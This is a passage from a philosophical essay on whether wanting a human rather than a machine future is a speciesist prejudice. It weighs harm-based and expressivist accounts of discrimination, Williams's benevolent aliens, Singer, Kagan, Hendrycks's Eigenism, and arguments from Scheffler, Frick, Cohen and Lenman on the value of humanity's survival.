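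Harm-based accounts of discrimination have trouble even when someone is rejected. In *Harmless Discrimination*, Slavny and Parr (2015) imagine Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge who turns away dark-skinned applicants because she dislikes being near them. She believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she secretly arranges extra places for them at Oxford. The applicants like both universities equally, and she hides her conduct so well that it does nothing to encourage racism. Slavny and Parr think, plausibly, that she still acts wrongly. But Helen rejects applicants who exist, so someone could condemn how she treats them and still say that the planner has wronged nobody.

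The main alternative is that discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. In *Discrimination and Disrespect*, Eidelson (2015) argues that discrimination is intrinsically wrong when it disrespects the personhood of those it disfavours. On his view, respecting a person's equal value means giving their interests the same weight as other people's unless we have a good reason to discount them. This is close to Singer's principle, so it might seem to leave the same gap.

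Two cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make the difficulty clearer. Both assume, for the sake of argument, that animals and humans have equal moral status. In one, a scientist performs painful experiments on animals because he wrongly believes they have a lower status. In the other, a scientist believes they are our equals and performs the same experiments anyway. The scientist with the false belief does not seem more disrespectful than the other. Eidelson can explain this, since both scientists fail to give the animals' interests equal weight when deciding what to do. But his explanation depends on there being animals in pain.

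Even so, the planner's reason may also bear on how he would treat people who do exist. If he would favour his own race when sharing out a scarce medicine between settlers of two races, then his choice of embryos comes from the same attitude that would lead him to neglect real people, and it is only by luck that his choice has no victims. When most people call him a racist, they seem to mean that he regards people of other races as mattering less, which is discriminatory on Horta's account even if he never injures anyone.

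Thomsen, in *No Disrespect*, would say that the planner's attitude reflects badly on his character but does not make his act wrong. People who accuse others of speciesism can accept this, because they are usually complaining about an attitude. Page, for example, called Musk a "specieist" for what Musk hoped would happen, not for anything he had done to a machine.

The strong version of the category-error objection therefore fails. Suppose someone wants a human future because she thinks a machine's happiness would matter less than a human's simply for being a machine's. She makes the same mistake as a man who thinks a pig's pain matters less because it is a pig's, even if the machines never exist. A defender of the strong version can insist that her judgment about machines is speciesist but her decision not to create them is not. But the defender then concedes that the argument against speciesism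 bears on our reasons for creating one kind of being rather than another, which the strong version denies.

The weak version still holds, because the planner's case is an example of a prejudiced preference about who exists. But premise 4 of the transfer argument requires every such preference to be prejudiced, and the case doesn't show that, since two people can want the same future when only one of them shares the planner's attitude.

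A harder case is a planner who would share out the medicine fairly but selects embryos of one race because he likes how it looks. Marway (2017), in *Should We Genetically Select for the Beauty Norm of Fair Skin?*, argues that choosing fair skin for its beauty is not trivial when racial hierarchies lie behind the taste. If the planner had selected only green-eyed embryos, we would think him eccentric. The difference seems to be that race has shaped how people treat each other in almost every part of life, and eye colour has not. Species is more like race in this respect, as our treatment of most pigs shows. Someone who says she just happens to prefer humans and has nothing against machines may be telling the truth, but she has reason to ask where the preference came from.

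### "We do not want any more like you"

The planner keeps his reasons secret. If he announced them, people of other races on Earth would learn what he thought of them, and they would have a complaint even though his choice of embryos had not otherwise affected them. Disability activists have made this kind of complaint for decades about tests that let parents avoid having a disabled child. *Hostile environments?* quotes the philosopher Susan Wendell, who writes that widespread selective abortion sends disabled people the message that "we do not want any more like you".

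Philosophers call this the expressivist objection. Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, divides it into the claim that choosing against disability expresses a negative judgment about disabled people and the claim that expressing this judgment wrongs them. The objection concerns wrongs to people already living with disabilities, so it does not depend on any complaint by children who were never born.

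Critics reply that the choice need not express any such judgment. A couple may doubt that their marriage could stand the strain. The philosopher Allen Buchanan adds that we can want less disability because we value disabled people and want them to have more opportunities, much as we fight cancer without looking down on cancer patients. Magnusson answers that we can cure a patient of cancer, but parents who test embryos avoid a disability only by selecting a different child. He also thinks that Buchanan's defence works for Tay-Sachs disease, which causes great suffering and an early death whatever society does. He thinks it works much less well for dwarfism, because many of the disadvantages come from stigma and poor accommodation, and many people with dwarfism are proud of it. Magnusson argues that if a government paid for tests to prevent the birth of children with dwarfism, citizens with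 dwarfism could reasonably take it as a statement that they were inferior.

If no AI is sentient yet, no AI is in the position of those citizens. A law against ever building sentient machines might express contempt for them, but if the law worked, no such machine would ever exist to be insulted. If some sentient AIs came to exist anyway, they could read the law and the speeches in favour of it, and a state that had said their kind should never exist would have trouble convincing them that it regarded them as equals. If some of today's systems are sentient, they might have this complaint now. The reason for the law would matter, as it does with disability. A ban meant to prevent machines from suffering would resemble screening for Tay-Sachs, while a ban on machines that were happy and did no harm would resemble screening for dwarfism.

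Other explanations of what is wrong with racial selection also depend on people who already exist. In 1993 a black woman in Italy had a white baby. She used a white donor's egg because she thought a white child would have a better future than a mixed-race child, not out of contempt. Marway (2023), in *Procreative Justice and genetic selection for skin colour*, argues that such choices can still complete a racial injustice, which gives parents a strong reason against them. Räsänen and colleagues think this asks too much. They hold that everyone should do their part against structural injustice in some way, and that racist parents who choose a white donor will usually have failed to. Both views require an unjust society whose injustice the parents complete or fail to oppose, and there can be no history of injustice to sentient machines before any have existed.

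Living humans, on the other hand, can hear what successionists say about them, so the expressivist objection gives them grounds for complaint. Someone who tells an audience that humanity should give way to better beings is almost literally telling them that we do not want any more like them. The successionist can borrow Buchanan's reply and say that he objects to human frailty and cruelty, not to humans. But most people do not think of being human as a disease, and he proposes to have no more humans, not to cure the ones we have. Magnusson's argument is mainly about governments, so it gives people less reason to complain about a philosopher's article than about a state that adopted succession as its policy.

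### Sorting the reasons for wanting a human future

If two people can want the same future for different reasons, we need a way to tell the reasons apart. Magnusson makes a similar point about a man who misses his uncle's birthday party. The man might have had to work or mistaken the date, but if he stayed away because he can't stand his uncle, it doesn't matter that he could have had a kinder reason.

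Uploaded human minds are a useful test because they separate things that usually go together. Suppose engineers could copy a woman's brain so exactly that the program had her memories, sense of humour and feelings. It would have a human past and a human way of thinking but no human body. We can ask whether someone who wants a human future would accept this program as an heir, and whether they would accept a sentient AI with good values but no human ancestor. The table gives the answers for four reasons for wanting a human future, assuming each time that it is the person's only reason.

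| Reason for wanting a human future | Uploaded human | Sentient AI with good values | Passes the label-swapping test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans should inherit it | No | No | No |
| Machines may feel nothing | Yes, if she believes it feels | Yes, if she believes it feels | Yes |
| AIs may have bad values | Yes, if the original person was good | Yes, once she can trust it | Yes |
| Attachment to people and their ways | Probably | Only if it shares in what she loves | Yes, if the attachment is not just to the species |

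Few people who think about uploads hold the bare preference for species. It would commit a woman to wanting the future to go to flesh-and-blood strangers rather than to her sister's uploaded mind, even if she were certain her sister could still feel. The disability scholar Adrienne Asch complained that prenatal tests let a single trait stand in for a whole person. Someone who rejects the sister for what she is made of also lets one trait stand in for the whole person.

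Doubt about consciousness passes the test because a consistent doubter would be just as wary of a human body that she believed was not conscious. If she thinks that only living tissue can feel, she will doubt the upload as much as any other machine, but if she thinks that feeling depends on how a system is organised, she will trust the upload more because it copies a brain. A better sign of prejudice than her arithmetic is whether she keeps raising the standard of evidence each time a machine meets it. The example of counting AI welfare at a quarter showed that we can't detect prejudice from the arithmetic.

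Distrust of AI values passes for a similar reason, since anyone who fears a cruel AI should also fear a tyrant's uploaded mind. But distrust can become stereotyping. An employer who fires a woman because women her age often take maternity leave is discriminating, even if he only cares about filling shifts. Before an AI exists, we can judge it only by how its makers plan to build it, and doing so isn't unfair. Once a particular AI has earned trust by any standard we would apply to a person, it is unfair to hold other AIs' failings against it.

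Attachment is the hardest to sort, because people can use the word for a bare preference for their species. Räsänen and colleagues describe a white couple, Lou and Sam, who need a sperm donor and want a child who looks like them. They choose a white donor, but skin colour is only one of many kinds of resemblance they consider, and they would have chosen a non-white donor who looked more like them overall. Räsänen and colleagues think this choice is permissible. Someone who loves human music, jokes and ways of mourning passes the same test if she would prefer machines that kept these things alive to humans who had forgotten them. Her attachment differs from the planner's attitude, though whether it can justify favouring a human future is a separate question.

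Most people will have several of these reasons at once, and a good reason does not cancel a bad one, just as the employer's concern for his shifts did not excuse him. We can test whether species matters to us in itself by removing the other reasons one at a time, as Alexander begins to do. He supposes that the AIs are provably conscious, live as separate individuals and care about art and philosophy, and he finds that "a residual core of resistance" still bothers him. The alien fleet example suggests that at least part of this resistance is an objection to a violent takeover. To remove that too, suppose that the AIs arrive peacefully, after humans have freely chosen to have no more children, and that they carry on everything we love. Someone who still objects, and can say only that the AIs are not human, is in the same position as the planner.

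## Loyalty to humanity and the value of its survival

Someone who rejects even the kindest machine successors only because they are not human seems to share the attitude of the man who wanted a planet of one race. Some philosophers deny this because they think that someone's being human is a good reason to care more about them, and needs no further justification. If they are right, premise 1 of the transfer argument is false as it stands, because it is sometimes permissible for humans to favour humans.

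### The benevolent aliens

The English philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of this view in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He argues that people who put humans first need only mean that humans are "more important to us". They need not believe, as critics of speciesism often suppose, that humans matter more in an absolute sense. Williams thinks nothing matters in that sense, because the universe has no point of view from which humans could rank high or low. He also thinks Singer's position has no better basis. Singer gives special protection to beings who are aware of themselves as existing over time, and Williams asks why self-awareness should count when being human does not. If it counts because we value it, then being human should count for the same reason.

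Williams also thinks that favouring humans works differently from racism. Racists rarely treated a person's race as reason enough. When asked to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. But when we hear that humans are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever they are, and if someone asks why, we don't cite a theory about intelligence. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that racists could also have treated race as reason enough. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that a fact about us can be deep even if it might have been otherwise. That is a fair reading of Williams, but a preference can be a prejudice even when no false theory is offered for it, as with the man who chose embryos of one race. Williams himself concedes that the difference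 doesn't prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice.

Williams draws another contrast between racism and our treatment of animals, and this one matters more for AI. Animals cannot ask for a justification or understand one, so the only moral question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only moral question about black people would already be prejudiced. A sentient AI that could argue would be in the same position as the people he was prejudiced against, because it could ask us why we put ourselves first. Williams saw that such a creature would raise a new question, and he used aliens to explore it.

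Williams imagines aliens who are kind, fair-minded and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from long experience that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of that attachment. He then supposes they decide that things will never go well in this part of the universe until we are gone. Some humans collaborate, and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". The resisters are appealing to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already rely on this loyalty whenever we help someone because they are human. We never have to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can reflect on its species and be loyal to it. He suspects that a collaborator who felt reluctant to see humanity removed would have to dismiss the feeling as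 one more prejudice. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

The aliens' two plans correspond to rule by a benevolent AI and to human extinction. But, as with Alexander's alien fleet, a person could resist both plans without any loyalty to her species, because nobody has agreed to either. We would need a peaceful case to find out whether species loyalty adds anything, and Williams does not discuss one.

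He also says that people who respect loyalty may rightly distrust the lies and violence that often come with it, and he observes that many people approve of group loyalty in the weak but disapprove of it in the powerful. By that standard, loyalty to humanity would look suspect while people owned sentient machines, but much better if the machines held more power than people.

### Singer's answer

The economist Tyler Cowen asked Singer about the aliens in *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (Conversations with Tyler, May 2023). Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would sign up to fight on their side. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer replied. His condition was that the aliens give full weight to human interests and not discount them as we discount those of animals. If they still correctly concluded that a better world required us to go, he would side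 with them. When Cowen accused him of selling out his fellow humans, Singer said he owed his species no loyalty above the general good, which he explained as "maximizing happiness and well-being for all of those affected by it".

Singer's answer combines a rejection of species loyalty with a duty to maximise welfare, and without that duty there would be no reason to join the aliens. A woman with no special loyalty to her species could give an alien's interests exactly the same weight as a human's and still resist, because she thinks it wrong to kill people to make room for happier ones. Singer's reasoning would also have him side with a nation of humans who correctly calculated that replacing the rest of us would maximise welfare, so the conflict need not involve another species.

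Singer's conditions are also demanding. Later in his conversation with Cowen, he says that when we can't be confident in our calculations, we may do better to follow ordinary rules, such as not stealing clients' money. A successionist acting on Singer's answer would have to calculate the welfare of beings who don't yet exist, and nobody knows how to check such a calculation. Singer also says that if humans and aliens had no common measure of happiness, he would not know what to do.

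Cowen also asked whether human extinction would be less of a tragedy if there were many intelligent aliens too far away to reach us. Singer said the loss would be the same, because the same amount of happiness would be gone. He thinks extinction is worse than the death of most people, but only because nobody would be left to repopulate the planet. If the only further loss is that of future generations, equally happy machines could in principle make up for it. People who disagree have to find some other value in the existence of humans.

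### Kagan's challenge

Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, challenges the principle of equal consideration itself. Jaquet presents Kagan's objection as a dilemma about what Singer means by "like interests".

If two interests are alike whenever they make an equal difference to well-being, the principle seems to have exceptions. Kagan imagines two prisoners who are equally miserable for equally long, one innocent and the other justly punished for a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's pain should count for more. If instead two interests are alike only when they are the same in every way that matters morally, the principle is hard to deny. But it then leaves open whether species matters morally, so Singer can't use it against someone who thinks species does.

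Singer replied that he means interests that make an equal difference to well-being, and that deterring crime can justify punishing criminals. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, because Kagan claims that deserved suffering matters less in itself, which can be true even if there are good reasons to punish. Jaquet adds that many people also give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, and nearly everyone thinks parents should give extra weight to their own children's interests.

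Singer could answer that parents think they owe their own children more than other children, not that their own children matter more. Jill's father owes her special care, just as other fathers owe special care to their own children. But if Singer weakens his principle to allow this, the principle also allows what Jaquet calls "indexical speciesism". On this view, humans have no higher moral status than anyone else but owe one another special consideration as members of the same species. A defender of a human future needs this version of speciesism. It is even-handed in a way, since sentient AIs could also owe one another special consideration.

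Jaquet argues that Singer can't rule out speciesism by appealing to human equality. A principle that gives equal weight to the interests of all humans is enough to explain human equality, and it doesn't cover pigs or machines. So anyone who infers the equality of all sentient beings from human equality has already assumed that species doesn't matter. Jaquet still thinks speciesism is wrong, because it discriminates on the basis of a merely biological property.

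Kagan's defence of speciesism ultimately relies on intuition. Some people find it obvious that human pain counts for more, and Kagan says Singer relies on intuition just as much when he draws the line at sentience. Hopster answers that a racist could also say it is obvious that white men's pain counts for more. He adds that intuitions favouring one's own group are self-serving, so they would be common whether or not they were true. He also cites evidence that people who score high on speciesism tend to score high on racism, sexism and homophobia. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* acknowledges that many philosophers have found Kagan's argument deeply unsatisfactory, but offers a different argument for his conclusion that a person can endorse speciesism without being prejudiced.

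Hopster's point about self-serving intuitions has some force, but it would also count against parental love, which evolution explains too. Few people stop favouring their children when they learn this. Besides the intuition, they can point to their relationship with a particular child. That relationship does not have to be biological, since parents owe an adopted daughter as much as any other. It is harder to say whether humans have a similar relationship with humanity as a whole.

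Kagan's own theory does not support putting humans before machines. He would give special consideration to any being who is rational and self-conscious, or could have been, which would include an AI that was both.

### One's own kind

Nina Panickssery, a frequent critic of successionists, agrees that it would be hard to justify a theory of value on which only biological humans matter. She says her opposition rests on a preference for her own kind, which she compares to her preference for her family. She prefers her family to strangers with similar traits, and she would not have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to their own, but she does expect them to share her wish that humanity should go on.

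Panickssery accepts that her descendants might be very different from her, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses it. She would accept chimpanzee-like ancestors gradually turning into humans, for example. She contrasts this with a world in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She cares about descent, so she isn't attached to the human species as it is now. She even allows that faithful uploads of her family, evolving at high speed, might be all right.

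The family comparison proves less than it seems to, because killing or sterilising anyone's relatives against their will is wrong whether or not one loves them. The chimpanzees would have the same complaint if the llamas decided for them. The role of partiality is clearer if the chimpanzees freely stop having young. Anyone who objects must then do so on behalf of chimpanzees who will never be born, and with whom the objector has no relationship. Some people report feeling no closer to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to a civilisation of machines. A preference also isn't justified just because it is innate. People have an innate urge to hurt those who oppose them, and many work hard to restrain it.

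In a 2026 series of essays, the writer L Rudolf L defends human priority without claiming that humans are objectively best. In one essay, a successionist offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that have more of everything people say they like about forests, such as greenness. Each time a visitor names another good thing about real trees, the successionist promises a plastic version. The visitor may be right to refuse even without a complete list of what makes a forest valuable, and L Rudolf L thinks the same goes for human life. L Rudolf L's cure for successionism is a kind of "territoriality", under which people may keep their place in the world and pursue their goals without proving that nothing better could replace them.

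Plastic plants are a weak test because most people would find them worse than real ones. A reader suggested a better test, a forest with living trees the size of redwoods, clear streams and no mosquitoes. Many people would be glad if such a forest existed somewhere, though they might not want it to replace every other forest. Territoriality fits that reaction well. It lets people defend what they have, and lets other people and sentient AIs do the same. So it is a good reply to someone who wants to remove humans, but it gives humans no special claim to galaxies that nobody occupies.

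### "Species impartiality" and replacement

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks impartiality itself is the danger. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argues that many people who build AI lean towards utilitarianism, and that its demand for "species impartiality" could lead them to accept our replacement. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and about another 5% because they expect AI to be fitter for survival. Hendrycks worries about what utilitarians at AI companies would do if the public voted to keep humans in charge and they thought this would prevent an enormous amount of future AI happiness. He doesn't say that they want humans to die out.

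His target, as he says, is total utilitarianism, but he describes impartiality as both having no preference for any species and caring only about the greatest sum of pleasure, which are separate commitments. The average view, the critical-level view and the prior existence view all give species no weight, and each can imply that a human future is better. A theory on which people have rights that no gain in happiness overrides can imply this too. If the public voted to keep humans in charge, someone who held such a theory could respect the vote and still count a machine's pain in full. Impartiality between species leads to replacement only when we add a duty to maximise happiness, a reason to create happy beings, and the prediction that machines would be happier or need fewer resources. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong found that utilitarianism is not the only threat to human priority, but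 giving up impartiality between species to avoid replacement has a serious drawback, since it would also weaken the case against factory farming.

### Weighting care by connection

Hendrycks would replace utilitarianism with his own theory, *Eigenism*, named after the German word for "own". It tells each agent to make the following sum as large as possible:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Here w is the well-being of each being that has any, human or not, and c is how closely that being is connected to the agent. The theory is egoism if c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if c is 1 for every sentient being. Hendrycks wants a theory between these two.

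He treats a person's identity as a pattern of information that includes memories, values and relationships. Everyone who carries a given part of the pattern gets an equal share of the credit for it. Suppose a woman's pattern has 10 units of information. Six are private memories, two are memories she shares only with her husband, and two are common knowledge among a thousand people, including both of them. She gets 6 + 1 + 0.002 units, or about 70% of the total. Her husband gets 1 + 0.002, or about 10%. Each of the other 998 people gets 0.02%.

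*Eigenism* estimates these weights for a typical person, using guesses about time spent together, shared projects and how fast memories fade. Hendrycks offers the numbers only as an illustration.

| Who | Weight of each | Number | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person herself | 0.577 | 1 | 0.577 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 1 | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | 1 | 0.070 |
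| Best friend | 0.020 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 1 | 0.0038 |
| Strangers of the same culture | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 300 million | 0.0022 |
| Foreign strangers | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.8 billion | 0.0049 |

The table shows that this is not loyalty to humanity, because the AI companion outweighs both the best friend and all the strangers on Earth put together. The family dog counts for more than three-quarters as much as all foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks says we have further reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone benefits from norms of cooperation, but those reasons come from what strangers can do for us and for the people we care about.

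In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog complains that the theory makes each of us matter 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. The weights in the table give about 900 billion. The blogger also objects that similarity is the wrong thing to care about. If a stranger's child thought more like you than your own child does, the theory would require you to save the stranger's child. Most parents want to save their children for the children's sake, and would be puzzled to hear that they were really saving part of themselves.

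Critics also say that the theory licenses racism and sexism. If shared information matters, then sharing a skin colour or a sex seems to matter somewhat. Hendrycks replies that shared traits such as race provide "negligible" reasons for concern because millions of people share them, so each person gets very little credit. Bentham's Bulldog answers that they should provide no reason at all. Hendrycks could restrict the pattern to psychological traits, which would exclude skin colour. But a stranger of the same culture still gets about twelve times the weight of one from a foreign culture, and in a segregated society, where culture follows race, a rule that favours one's own culture will also favour one's own race.

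Hendrycks's claim that the theory prevents replacement is also doubtful. He applies the theory to a whole community, whose pattern consists of its shared history, laws and relationships. Newcomers who carry only generic parts of the pattern share the credit for those parts with everyone else, so even a trillion of them can count for no more than those parts are worth. If the newcomers are barely happy, they lower the total, because they take credit away from people who are better off. This does block the repugnant conclusion, in which a large enough population makes up for poor lives.

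But the rule limits how much the newcomers' numbers count without limiting how much their happiness counts. Suppose humans have a welfare of 50 each and carry the whole pattern, so the community scores 50. If machines replaced them and carried a tenth of the pattern, the community would score a tenth of each machine's welfare, so its score would rise if each machine had a welfare above 500. If machines trained on human writing carried half the pattern, their welfare would only need to be above 100. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries might reach either level. The theory makes replacement harder to justify than the total view does, but doesn't rule it out.

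A simpler argument in *Eigenism* survives these objections. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for an AI that turns electricity into bliss. The mayor should refuse, because officials have a duty to act on behalf of the people they serve. She can have that duty without thinking that Chicagoans matter more than anyone else or resemble her. If sentient AIs became residents of Chicago, she would owe the duty to them too. A government therefore doesn't need a theory that machines matter less in order to put its citizens before machines that nobody has built.

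### Wanting a child of one's own

Most partiality leaves someone worse off. If a father spends his savings on his daughter's education when the money could have saved strangers' children from malaria, those children lose out. We let parents favour their own children, but only within limits. A father may not steal medicine from another child, for example.

It is easier to defend partiality in creating beings than in weighing the interests of beings who exist. A couple who have a baby instead of building a sentient robot take nothing from the robot, and they owe it no consideration because it doesn't exist. An orphan they could have adopted, however, has an interest in having a family. Most people think the couple may still conceive, but they should at least take the orphan's interest into account.

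Partiality in creation is harder to defend in another respect. The father can point to his relationship with his daughter, but the couple have no relationship with a child they haven't conceived. They only wish for one, and perhaps wish to see something of their parents or each other in the child's face. People who want humanity to continue can have similar wishes about the future, and acting on them need not imply that machines matter less. But if they despised machines, they would be open to the same objection as the man who chose the embryos, even though he too took nothing from anyone.

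The comparison is also limited because the couple are deciding only about their own family. Wanting a child of their own gives them no right to stop their neighbours from adopting. Someone who wants to prevent everyone from creating machine successors needs a different reason, such as the danger the machines would pose or the risk that they would suffer. Once a sentient AI exists, it is in the orphan's position rather than the unbuilt robot's.

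### Why humanity's survival might matter

These reasons depend on what particular people happen to want. Several philosophers have argued that humanity's survival has value beyond its importance to those people, and their arguments don't rely on the happiness of the people who would be born.

Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) asks readers to imagine learning that they will live out a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In another version, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks many people would lose heart. A cancer researcher might see little point in continuing if a cure would come too late to help anyone. He thinks that even activities with no distant goal, such as writing novels, might seem less worthwhile. If he is right, much of what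 gives our lives value depends on strangers who will live after us.

The infertile world resembles a peaceful replacement, except that nobody comes next. Having conscious machines come next would help some projects more than others. A mathematician could be glad that they would take up her unsolved problems, but the cancer researcher would still have no patients to save. A woman who spent her life keeping her grandmother's language alive would need successors who wanted to speak it. Scheffler's argument therefore gives living people a reason to care who follows them, but it doesn't require those successors to be human. It also depends on a prediction about how people would feel, which might not be true of everyone.

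In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) studied how people judge extinction, using samples of the British and American public and British students, 2,507 people in total. In the main experiment, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Of the 213 people who saw the basic version, 50 (23%) chose the second difference, so most did not think extinction was uniquely bad.

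The figure rose to about 44% when the victims were zebras, and to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. When participants were told that humanity would go on to a utopian future if it survived, roughly three-quarters thought extinction was uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people asked about a deadly catastrophe think mainly of the people who die, and less of the future that is lost. The sterilisation scenario is the closest to a peaceful replacement, yet about half the participants given it did not see humanity's ending as the greater loss. But none of these scenarios had machines living on after us, so we can't tell whether happy successors would have made extinction seem less bad.

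Johann Frick's account of conditional reasons gives us no reason to create happy people for their own sake, so he needs another explanation of why extinction would be bad. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity, with its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end. He thinks the right response to this kind of value is to want humanity to survive, as we might want a culture or an animal species to survive, rather than to produce as many people as possible.

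A civilisation of sentient machines could have all the capacities Frick lists, and would then presumably have final value too. But that would not make humanity expendable, just as a second great language doesn't make the first expendable. Frick's view supports keeping humans in existence but gives little guidance on how many there should be or how much they should control. Keeping a few small human communities, as Shiller suggests, might largely satisfy it, so it gives little support to the case for a human future in space.

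In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen argues more generally that we have reason to keep particular existing things of value, even if we could replace them with things of somewhat greater value. His example is All Souls, his Oxford college, which he wanted to preserve as it was, even if reforms would produce a better college. Someone who would swap any painting for a slightly better one seems to care about the amount of beauty and not about any particular painting. Cohen thought that people who always maximise value make the same mistake.

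Cohen's argument, applied to humanity, counts against Shiller's plan without discounting anyone's interests. It also passes the label-swapping test, since it would equally favour keeping machines that were already here. Cohen did not think this reason to conserve was absolute, so a large enough gain could outweigh it. He also did not extend it to injustice, which has no value to conserve. It is unclear, though, which changes would amount to losing humanity, since it has already changed a great deal since the last ice age.

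James Lenman doubts that human extinction is bad from any impartial point of view. He points out in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) that humanity will die out eventually, so the question is only whether later is better than sooner. Even if we value there being humans, as we might value there being rhinoceroses, he doesn't see why the universe should be better for containing them for longer. Someone who thinks each extra generation of happy people adds value will disagree, but on that view the value lies in the happy lives, and the lives of happy machines could add value too.

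Lenman does think we have reason to prevent our extinction, because it matters to each generation. People care about their children and projects, and the last generation might have a hard and lonely old age with nobody younger to look after them. Such reasons depend on the point of view of people living at a particular time, much as Williams thought that humans are important to us and not to the universe. These reasons count heavily against an extinction that people do not want. If a generation freely decided to be the last, and machines cared for its members well and carried on the work they loved, most of Lenman's reasons would no longer apply.
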